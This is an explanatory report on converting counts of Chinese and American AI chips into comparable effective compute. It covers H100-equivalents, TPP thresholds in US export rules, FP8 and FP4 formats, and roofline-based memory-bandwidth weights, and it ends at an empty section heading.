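# Converting Chinese AI chip counts into compute comparable with United States capacity

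## Why a count of chips does not measure computing power

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the arithmetic that computers can carry out to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China, and analysts have tried to work out how much compute China has and how it compares with American capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can access, and treats such a figure as necessary for judging whether the restrictions work. It claims that its total is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

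Counting chips is a misleading way to compare the computing power of countries or companies, because chips differ so much in performance. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million it estimates for the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI also converts each type of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, that would have the same peak arithmetic performance. Measured this way, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. These figures compare only peak performance, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind in use because the software that runs on them is less mature.

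### What an AI chip does

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying its parameters, a very large set of numbers, by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does a great many of these operations at once. The logic die, a piece of silicon packed with arithmetic units, does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the die. Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either one die or a finished package with several. Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C each contain two logic dies, so for these chips a count of dies would be double a count of packages.

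Peak throughput is the most arithmetic operations per second that a chip can perform in theory. It is usually measured in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) or PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s). The figure depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number: 16 in FP16, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) explains that using fewer bits allows more operations per second but usually causes more calculation errors. A peak figure means little unless its format is given. Nvidia's B300, for example, has a peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s at FP16 and 13,500 at FP4.

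Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model and its working data fits on one chip. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads that data, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth matters more depends on the job. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit in training. It is usually also the limit in prefill, the stage in which a running model reads the user's prompt, because the chip can process many words for each parameter it fetches. Decode, the stage that produces the answer, generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read parameters and stored results from memory again, and it does little arithmetic on each value it reads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, names memory access as the main bottleneck in decode.

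Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Interconnect bandwidth, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), is how fast one chip can send data to others. The fastest links connect only a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, which has 72 chips in an Nvidia rack and 384 in Huawei's CloudMatrix system. Slow links delay training and can also take up processing capacity. Zhao and colleagues trained on H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced link bandwidth, and at times assigned up to 20 of each chip's processing blocks to communication, which left fewer for the model's calculations.

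Utilization can mean two things. Fleet utilization is the share of all chips owned that are working at a given moment. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak throughput that a running job turns into useful model arithmetic. No chip reaches its peak throughput. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which an H100 achieved 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on plain matrix multiplication, 70–75% of its specified 16-bit peak. The share is lower over a whole training run because chips also wait for one another.

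There is less evidence for Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek found that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60% of the H100's rated peak, which gives 593 TFLOP/s, or roughly 80% of the 910C's peak. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the speed an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C would reach only 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, less than 60% of its peak.

### The chips

About a dozen chip models make up most of what analysts count. The peak performance figures below are for FP16 unless marked otherwise. Most of the specifications come from Blablová and Rahman or, for the Ascend 950 series, from Epoch AI.

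- **A100** (2020): Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, with 312 TFLOP/s and 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth.
- **A800**: an A100 for the Chinese market, with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s.
- **H100** (2022): the first chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, with 989 TFLOP/s and 3.3 TB/s, and the usual yardstick for all the others.
- **H800**: an H100 for the Chinese market, with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.
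- **H200** (2024): the H100's logic die with more and faster memory.
- **H20**: a Hopper chip for the Chinese market, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic but generous memory bandwidth.
- **B200** (2024): a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 2,250 TFLOP/s, 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s.
- **B300** (2025): the stronger Blackwell, with 2,500 TFLOP/s, 288 GB and the same 8 TB/s.
- **Ascend 910B** (2022): Huawei's counterpart to the A100, with 376 TFLOP/s and 1.6 TB/s.
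- **Ascend 910C** (2024): Huawei's best chip of 2025, with 752 TFLOP/s and 3.2 TB/s.
- **Ascend 950PR** (2026): a Huawei chip for prefill, with 1,000 TFLOP/s at FP8, 128 GB of cheaper memory and only 1.6 TB/s.
- **Ascend 950DT** (planned for late 2026): the 950PR's compute die with 144 GB of faster memory, at 4 TB/s.

A single number is a poor measure of a chip's performance. The two Ascend 950s, for example, have the same peak arithmetic speed, but one reads its memory two and a half times as fast as the other.

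### Which Nvidia chips China could buy, and when

Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 exist because of American export rules, and China's stock includes chips bought under each version of those rules. Chinese companies could buy the A100 freely until late August 2022. The US government then notified Nvidia that it needed a license to export certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls*. Nvidia identifies those chips as the A100 and H100. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a general rule on October 7, 2022.

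That rule restricted chips that met two thresholds, one for total processing performance (TPP) and one for link speed. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800, and its links ran at the limit of 600 GB/s. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be restricted, Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. For about a year it could legally sell China the A800 and H800, which had essentially the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Bureau relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could easily adjust.

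In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17 and revised the definition of a restricted chip. According to CSIS, the new definition dropped the link-speed test, lowered the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a test of performance density, meaning TPP relative to die area. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses. For its next China design, the H20, Nvidia cut most of the arithmetic performance but kept the memory bandwidth, which the rule did not limit. Nvidia sold the H20 until April 9, 2025, when the government told the company that it, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, also needed a license.

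The US licensed some H20 sales from August 2025, but by the end of the year Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip, the Institute for Progress reported. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, which the administration imposed as an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 uses the H100's logic die, so it has a TPP of about 15,800, almost ten times the 2023 threshold. Few chips shipped as a result. Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and in November the company stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*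 (2026) reported.

This history complicates the conversion because regulators limited whatever property they were measuring at the time, and Nvidia built chips that were weak in that property and strong in the rest. An analyst who compares only peak throughput would therefore rate an H800 as equal to an H100, although the H800's links to other chips are less than half as fast. The same analyst would rate an H20 far lower, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving a finished model to users.

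### From a count to effective compute

Effective compute is the computing work that a stock of chips can deliver on a stated workload, after corrections to its peak specifications. (Some writers use the term for hardware multiplied by progress in algorithms, which is not the sense used here.) The conversion from a count has the same form whatever the chips:

**Effective compute = sum over chip types of (number of chips × weight per chip × share in use × share of peak achieved)**

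The weight per chip is the chip's peak performance as a multiple of a reference chip's, commonly the H100's. The share in use is fleet utilization. The share of peak achieved is MFU for training, or a corresponding figure for another job, and it has to measure the same kind of performance as the weight. An analyst who weights chips by memory bandwidth, for example, needs the share of peak bandwidth achieved. Weights based on measured speeds already include this share, so applying it again would count it twice.

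Two hypothetical fleets of a million chips each illustrate the formula. Fleet A resembles a Chinese stock of H20s and older Huawei chips, and Fleet B resembles an American stock of H100s and B200s. Each chip's weight is its peak 16-bit throughput relative to the H100's: 0.15 for the H20, 0.38 for the Ascend 910B, 1 for the H100 and 2.28 for the B200. The two utilization shares are also hypothetical.

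| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700,000 H20 and 300,000 Ascend 910B | 500,000 H100 and 500,000 B200 |
| Number × weight | 219,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Share in use | 60% | 70% |
| Share of peak achieved | 30% | 35% |
| Effective compute (H100s at full peak) | about 39,000 | about 402,000 |

Fleet B has ten times the effective compute of Fleet A. Most of the difference, a factor of 7.5, comes from the weights. The rest, a factor of nearly 1.4, is the product of the modest advantages in utilization.

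The tenfold gap holds only for work limited by arithmetic speed. If both fleets instead spend their time on decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth, a B200 counts as 2.42 H100s and an Ascend 910B as 0.48. Counting the H20 as 1, in line with ChinaTalk's view of it, Fleet A comes to 844,000 H100 equivalents before utilization and Fleet B to 1,710,000. With the same utilization shares as before, Fleet B's lead shrinks from tenfold to less than threefold, even though neither fleet's chip count has changed. A ratio between the fleets is therefore ambiguous unless the workload is stated.

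A chip count also needs a stated boundary. It can cover the chips inside a country or those its companies can use, including machines they rent abroad. It can cover everything accumulated to date (a stock) or one year's additions (a flow). Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, which gives a ratio of about 25 to 1, covers one year's production by the two companies. The ratio does not measure American compute against Chinese compute, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker.

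Because the four terms are multiplied together, their errors compound. An analyst who sets each term 20% too high ends up with slightly more than double the true figure. Comparisons are less affected by these errors, since any factor that is equal on both sides cancels out. If Chinese and American operators keep the same share of their chips busy, for example, an analyst can compare them without knowing that share. Differences in the kind of chip, or in how well each side's software and networks use it, do not cancel out.

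## The H100-equivalent and the choice of number format

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both weight chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). To find a chip's weight, they divide its peak throughput at eight bits by the H100's, which is 1,979 TFLOP/s. The H20 has a peak of 296 TFLOP/s at FP8, so its weight is 0.15, and 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100e.

Both throughput figures have to be dense, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises sparse figures, which assume that half of a model's parameters are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Its sparse figure for the H100 is 3,958 TFLOP/s, twice the dense one. Dividing another chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense figure therefore gives that chip about double its proper weight.

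The A100 and the Ascend 910B cannot calculate in FP8, but they support INT8, which stores whole numbers in eight bits. Epoch AI's dataset of chip sales uses each chip's highest rating in any format of eight bits or more. For the A100 this is 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, which gives a weight of 0.32.

The Ascend 910C is harder to convert to H100-equivalents because it lacks FP8 and has no published INT8 figure. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at FP16 instead. A common figure for the 910C is 780 TFLOP/s, against 989 for the H100, which gives a weight of 0.79. In the sales dataset, Epoch AI assumes that the 910C runs INT8 twice as fast as FP16, at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, which gives 0.76 to 0.81. The methods agree because the H100 also runs twice as fast at eight bits as at 16. Both credit the 910C with an eight-bit speedup that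 Huawei has not documented. If the chip ran no faster at eight bits than at 16, its weight for eight-bit work would be 780 ÷ 1,979, or 0.39.

### Weights for the main chips

The table applies the same division to the chips that appear in most estimates. For the smaller Chinese designers, the weights are calculated from ChinaTalk's figures for the number of chips each company has shipped and their total in H100e, so each weight is an average over the models the company sold.

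| Chip | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 1,979 at FP8 | 1.00 |
| A100, A800 | 624 at INT8 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 296 at FP8 | 0.15 |
| B200 or B300 in an eight-chip server | 4,500 at FP8 | 2.27 |
| B200 or B300 in a GB200 or GB300 system | 5,000 at FP8 | 2.53 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 at INT8 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752–800 at FP16 | 0.76–0.81 |
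| Huawei Ascend 950PR, 950DT | 1,000 at FP8 | 0.51 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 at INT8 | 0.26 |
| MetaX | – | 0.24 |
| Enflame, Biren | – | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | – | 0.18 |
| Hygon | – | 0.17 |
| Alibaba T-Head, Moore Threads | – | 0.15 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | – | 0.13 |

Blackwell chips have two weights because Nvidia rates them about 10% higher in its GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine them with Nvidia CPUs. Most Blackwells ship in these systems, so analysts often give the B200 a weight of 2.5.

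The Chinese weights are less certain. Published FP16 figures for the 910B run from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, depending on the version, and 320 is the most common. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values from the whole range and reports the spread of the results. The weight for the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon, depends on which specification the analyst trusts. The reported INT8 figure gives a weight of 0.26. A slide that a Chinese news outlet attributed to Cambricon's co-founder lists 345 TFLOP/s at FP16, which gives a weight of 0.35.

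The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, counts as fewer H100-equivalents (H100e) than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters. Huawei probably did this because smaller dies are less prone to defects, so a larger share of them can be used. The H100e measure also excludes the 950's FP4 performance of 2,000 TFLOP/s, which matches the H100's performance at FP8.

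### Huawei's 2026 output, worked through

Epoch AI estimated from the supply of memory that Huawei could make 750,000 950PR, 430,000 910C and 320,000 950DT chips in 2026.

| Chip | Number | Weight | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 780 ÷ 989 = 0.789 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.505 | 162,000 |
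| Total | 1,500,000 | 0.587 on average | 880,000 |

The choice among published specifications for the 910C makes little difference to the total, which is 868,000 H100e at 752 TFLOP/s and 889,000 at 800 TFLOP/s. The assumption about eight-bit speed matters more. If the 910C ran no faster with eight-bit numbers, the total would fall to 710,000 H100e.

Nvidia's chips for the same year average 3.9 H100e each, 6.6 times Huawei's average. Multiplying this by Nvidia's fourfold lead in the number of chips gives Epoch AI's ratio of roughly 25 to 1. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

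### Total processing performance in US rules

American regulators measure chips by TPP, which is dense throughput times bit length, rather than by H100e. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. For the H100, FP16 gives 989 × 16 and FP8 gives 1,979 × 8, both about 15,800. TPP and H100e rank chips in the same order as long as halving the bit length doubles each chip's throughput.

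The B300 breaks this pattern because it runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8. In a GB300 system, its 5,000 TFLOP/s at FP8 would give a TPP of 40,000, but its 15,000 TFLOP/s at FP4 gives 60,000. Its TPP is the higher figure. A B300 is therefore worth 3.79 H100s by TPP but 2.53 by FP8 throughput. The Institute for Progress objects that TPP treats operations in different formats as interchangeable, although for many AI jobs they are not. Epoch AI's Huawei report describes its H100e figures as based on "total processing power (TPP)", but a footnote defines them by dense FP8 throughput.

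The choice of number format changes how the H20 compares with the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for China with half the B300's performance. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes the B30A as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, based on the ratio of their TPPs (30,000 to 2,368). At FP8, the B30A would have about 2,500 TFLOP/s, or 8.4 times the H20's throughput.

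US rules use TPP mainly to decide which chips need a license. A TPP of 4,800 is enough at any performance density, while a lower TPP of at least 1,600 counts only if the density is at least 5.92, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The H20 met neither test because its TPP was 2,368 and its density was below 5.92.

Regulators can also use TPP to limit the total compute a country buys, as the Commerce Department did in its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most countries outside a group of close allies could have imported up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027 with a presumption of approval, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. China had no such allowance, and the department would normally have refused its applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*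 explains that approved companies would have had separate allowances, also in TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts these at up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027 for companies based outside the allied group.

The country limit equals the total TPP of about 50,000 H100s. A country that used its full limit on B300s in GB300 systems could have bought only 13,200, because each counts as 60,000 TPP. At FP8, those chips would have provided about 33,000 H100e, a third less than if the country had used the limit on H100s.

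These limits never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. However, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in a decision dated May 12, 2026 that the department had not completed the rescission and that the rule remained legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier described the rule's status the same way in its mid-2026 update.

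The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales possible, took effect on January 15, 2026. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It also caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States. Because the cap compares each product only with itself, the TPP per chip cancels out, so the cap effectively limits the number of chips.

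The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the range is the same in H100e. The report adds that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers if the supply of the memory both chips use were fixed. At 2.27 H100e each, the delayed B200s would amount to about 170,000 H100e, or 1.7 times the compute China would gain.

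### Converting between B300e and H100e

Newer estimates sometimes use the B300-equivalent (B300e). The Institute for Progress defines this unit by TPP, which is 60,000 for the B300 and 15,832 for the H100, so one B300e equals 3.79 H100e. It estimates that US chip designers produced 3.67 million B300e (13.9 million H100e) in 2025 and projects 6.89 million (26.1 million H100e) for 2026.

The conversion makes estimates by different groups comparable. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 production at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Dividing the central figure by 3.79 gives 140,000 B300e. The Institute for Progress collected five analysts' estimates for the same year, which run from 40,000 to 146,000 B300e, so Epoch AI's figure is close to the highest.

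Dividing by 3.79 works for Huawei's chips because their weights are the same by TPP as by eight-bit throughput. It does not work for a total that includes many B300s, because each B300 counts as 3.79 H100e by TPP but 2.53 in Epoch AI's unit. No single factor corrects a total that also includes H100s and B200s, since those chips have the same weight in both units. An analyst has to reweight the count of each chip type. Two American totals in "H100-equivalents" can therefore differ substantially even if they use the same chip counts.

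### How far FP4 changes the comparison

The Ascend 950 and the B300 can both calculate in FP4, but the B300 gains more from it. At FP8 the B300 has 4.5 times the Ascend 950's throughput (4.5 against 1 PFLOP/s), and at FP4 it has 6.75 times (13.5 against 2 PFLOP/s). The B300's lead grows even more over chips with no FP4 mode, because its speed triples while theirs stays the same. The table compares a B300 in an eight-chip server with four chips that China has or could buy, using Epoch AI's assumption that the 910C doubles its speed at eight bits.

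| Other chip | B300's lead with both at eight bits | B300's lead at FP4, other chip in its fastest format |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Ascend 950 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| H20 | 15 | 46 |

The same choice explains why the Institute for Progress has published several figures for the American lead in compute produced in 2026. All of them assume that the United States exports no AI chips to China and that nobody smuggles any. In October 2025 it put the lead at 31 to 1, assuming that American companies would receive 5.17 million B300e, three-quarters of the 6.89 million from US designers, and that Chinese designers would produce 167,000.

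In its December 2025 report on Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress replaced the figure of 31 with a range of 21 to 49, depending on whether developers use FP4. At FP8, a B300 loses a third of the weight that TPP gives it, which reduces 31 to just under 21. If developers can use FP4, the throughput of chips that support it triples. The report applies this gain to 70% of American compute. This includes all of Nvidia's chips, which make up 63%, and about half of Google's TPUs, whose four-bit format is useful for running models but not for training them. American compute then rises by a factor of 2.4 (0.3 + 0.7 × 3), which raises the lead from just under 21 to about 49.

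The upper figure is probably too high, even if developers adopt FP4 fully. The Institute for Progress assumes that China's chips gain nothing from FP4 because neither Huawei's chips nor Nvidia's Hoppers support it. That holds for the 910C but not for the Ascend 950, whose throughput doubles with FP4. In Epoch AI's production mix for 2026, the two 950 models provide 61% of Huawei's H100e. The Institute for Progress assumes that Huawei accounts for two-thirds of Chinese production. If the remaining third gained nothing, China's total would still rise by about 40% with FP4, and the American lead would be about 35 to 1 instead of 49 to 1.

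### Whether developers can use FP4

The Institute for Progress mainly uses FP8 because, it argues, a faster format adds no useful compute until developers can run their work in it. In December 2025 it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and even FP8 training was at an early stage, with most models still trained in 16-bit formats. Some of the largest developers could not switch to FP4 with their existing hardware, because Google trained on its TPUs and Anthropic used TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, none of which supported four-bit training.

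A model that stores its parameters in four bits does not necessarily use the chip's FP4 arithmetic. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS with a mixture of formats, some longer than four bits, so Nvidia's chips have to calculate at FP8 speed, according to the Institute for Progress. Hopper chips can run four-bit models similarly, reading the parameters from memory in FP4 and calculating in FP8. In decode, where reading from memory is usually the limit, this gives most of the benefit of the shorter format because each parameter needs half as much bandwidth as in FP8, and Blackwell's faster FP4 arithmetic adds little.

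The case for FP4 is stronger in work that depends on arithmetic speed. Developers were already trying to run prefill entirely in FP4 when the report appeared. Nvidia has introduced its own version of the format, NVFP4, for training and tested it on a 12-billion-parameter model, with little loss of quality compared with FP8. OpenAI, xAI and Meta rely on Nvidia chips that support NVFP4. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that, as of December 2025, it was still unclear whether AI companies could train effectively in FP4 alone.

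An Epoch AI analysis that the report cites found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widespread in training. The first Blackwells shipped in late 2024, so if FP4 follows that pattern, it will become common in training around 2028. Until then, the FP8 figure is the better guide to training, though prefill could move toward the FP4 figure sooner. A comparison that uses FP4 for every American chip and every job describes what the hardware could do if software caught up.

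The format also affects how much the H200 is worth to China. The Institute for Progress calculates that a Chinese company would have to spend about 50% more on H200s to match the training throughput of a B300 cluster at FP8. If the B300 cluster could use FP4, matching it with H200s would cost about five times as much as the cluster itself. With unrestricted H200 exports, the institute estimates that the American lead in compute produced in 2026 would be between 1.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1, depending on how many chips China buys and how widely developers adopt FP4.

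### The claim that Blackwell is 30 times faster

Vendors' performance claims often combine a change of number format with other advantages. Nvidia has advertised the GB200 as 30 times faster than the H200 at running models. As a weight, 30 would be about 12 times the GB200's 2.53 H100e. The Institute for Progress broke the claim down into its parts:

- **Number format.** Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. With both in FP8, the GB200's peak throughput halves, so the report divides the claim by 2.
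- **Network.** The test used a very large model that had to respond quickly to each user, with the work spread over up to 64 chips. The GB200's fastest network joins 72 chips, but the H200's joins only eight. The report attributes a factor of 3.5 to this.
- **Price.** The H200 is cheaper, so a buyer can afford more of them. The report divides by a further 2.5.

Together these corrections come to a factor of about 18, which leaves the GB200 with 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar. The network correction is the most doubtful. It assumes that Chinese companies could link H200s in groups much larger than eight, which Nvidia once advertised for Hopper chips but no longer appears to offer. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that without such links, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar for large models at typical commercial speeds. The gap disappears when users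 can accept slow responses.

The price correction is useful to a buyer but should not affect a chip's weight, because the chips in a count have already been bought. With only the format and network corrections, the claimed 30-fold advantage falls to about 4.3-fold per chip. Nvidia's own comparison of a B200 and an H200, with the B200 in FP8 and no large network, also gives 4.3. That is well above the B200's lead in FP8 throughput (2.3 times) or memory bandwidth (1.7 times), so an H100e weight can understate a newer chip's advantage even after correcting for exaggerated advertising.

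## Memory bandwidth and the weight of a chip for inference

H100e figures ignore memory, so they can greatly undervalue a chip like the H20 for inference (running a finished model). An analyst can correct for this by weighting each chip by its memory bandwidth divided by the H100's. The choice of weight matters for China because the H20 is the most numerous chip in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute.

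### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate the highest speed at which a chip could run a job. It compares the chip's peak throughput with the rate at which its memory can supply data:

**Attainable throughput = the lesser of peak throughput and memory bandwidth × operations per byte**

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a job does on each byte the chip reads from memory. When this number is below the chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data, and bandwidth limits the job's speed. Above that threshold, the limit is peak throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 3.35 TB/s, which puts its threshold at 591 operations per byte. The H20, with 296 TFLOP/s and 4.0 TB/s, has a threshold of 74.

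In FP8 each parameter takes up one byte. During decode the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so a single user's request needs two operations per byte. Operators raise this ratio by batching, or serving many requests at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. A batch of 32 requests raises the ratio to 64. The gain is smaller when conversations are long, because the chip must also read the stored results of each request's earlier text (the KV cache), which requests mostly do not share. Prefill involves far more operations per byte than decode.

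The table applies the formula to both chips, ignoring the KV cache.

| Job | Operations per byte | H20 (TFLOP/s) | H100 (TFLOP/s) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one request | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 1.19 |
| Decode, 32 requests | 64 | 256 | 214 | 1.19 |
| Decode, 100 requests | 200 | 296 | 670 | 0.44 |
| Prefill of a long prompt | 1,000 | 296 | 1,979 | 0.15 |

When serving one request at a time, the H100 uses about 0.3% of its peak throughput, and the H20 is 19% faster. The H20 remains faster up to 88 operations per byte, which corresponds to a batch of 44 requests. Beyond that, the H100 is faster, and its advantage grows until it is almost seven times as fast.

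Batch size is therefore crucial, and operators choose it by weighing total output against the speed each user gets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the MLPerf benchmarks of November 2026. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user. An operator that promises fast answers has to keep batches small, which favors chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed.

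The roofline is an upper limit on speed, and real speeds fall below it. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats a shortfall as a sign that the software needs more work, such as dividing the model among chips differently.

### The H20's two weights

The H20 has 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the H100 has 3.35 TB/s, so the H20's bandwidth weight is 1.19, compared with an arithmetic weight of 0.15. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought 1,495,352 H20s. These equal about 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and 1.79 million by bandwidth, eight times as many.

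The larger figure suits decode in small and medium batches. It supports ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving a model, but only for that part of the work. A chip that serves users on its own also has to process their prompts, which the H20 does at 15% of the H100's speed.

An analyst cannot add the 1.79 million to an H100e total for China's other chips, because the sum would mix two units and measure neither arithmetic nor bandwidth. ChinaTalk's total for all the compute China owns or can access is 2.8 million H100e. Replacing only the H20s' share of that total with the 1.79 million would raise it to almost 4.4 million.

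### The American fleet in the same unit

For the same reason, a comparison between two countries has to weight both fleets by bandwidth. Suppose China has a million H20s and the United States has a million H200s. The United States leads by 6.7 to 1 in arithmetic throughput and by 1.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth. If an analyst weights the H20s by bandwidth but counts each H200 as one H100e, the Chinese fleet appears to be 19% ahead.

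The table gives both weights for the main chips. The bandwidths of the H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Arithmetic weight | Bandwidth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| B200, B300 | 8.0 | 2.27–2.53 | 2.39 |
| H20 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910B | 1.6 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.48 |
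| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 0.51 | 1.19 |

Blackwell chips have nearly the same weight by either measure, so the total for a fleet made up mostly of Blackwells changes little. Most Chinese chips gain weight when measured by bandwidth, and the H20 gains by far the most. Switching to bandwidth therefore narrows the American lead, by an amount that depends mainly on how many H20s China has.

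A bandwidth count needs more information than an H100e count, which treats the H100 and H200 alike. The H100 has five stacks of HBM, while the H200 has six of a more advanced type, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the two chips, so to estimate the total bandwidth shipped worldwide, Epoch AI models the switch from H100 to H200 as an S-shaped curve fitted to six public data points. When a chip comes in several versions, Epoch AI uses the bandwidth of the most popular one, or the geometric mean of all versions if it cannot tell which sold best.

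### Two Ascend 950s with one arithmetic weight

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same arithmetic weight because they share a compute die, but their memory bandwidth differs. In the roofline model, the 950PR needs 625 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950DT needs 250. Prefill usually performs more operations per byte than either chip needs, so the chips should run it at about the same speed. In decode, the 950DT could be up to 2.5 times as fast.

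Epoch AI attributes the difference to a shortage of memory. Chinese manufacturers could make little HBM at the start of 2026, so Huawei probably gave the 950PR slower, more plentiful memory similar to the LPDDR in phones and laptops. It kept the HBM for the 950DT, where bandwidth matters most. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026. The 950PRs would provide more than twice as much compute in H100e, but the 950DTs would have slightly more total memory bandwidth, equal to that of 382,000 H100s compared with 358,000 for the 950PRs.

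Even a separate weight for each model is approximate. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that both chips come in many variants with different core counts and memory. Many dies and memory stacks fall short of the target specification, and Huawei sells the weaker ones together as lower-grade chips. Shan and Patel describe the memory of the 950PR they tested as HBM, which conflicts with Epoch AI's inference.

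### Huawei's output by bandwidth

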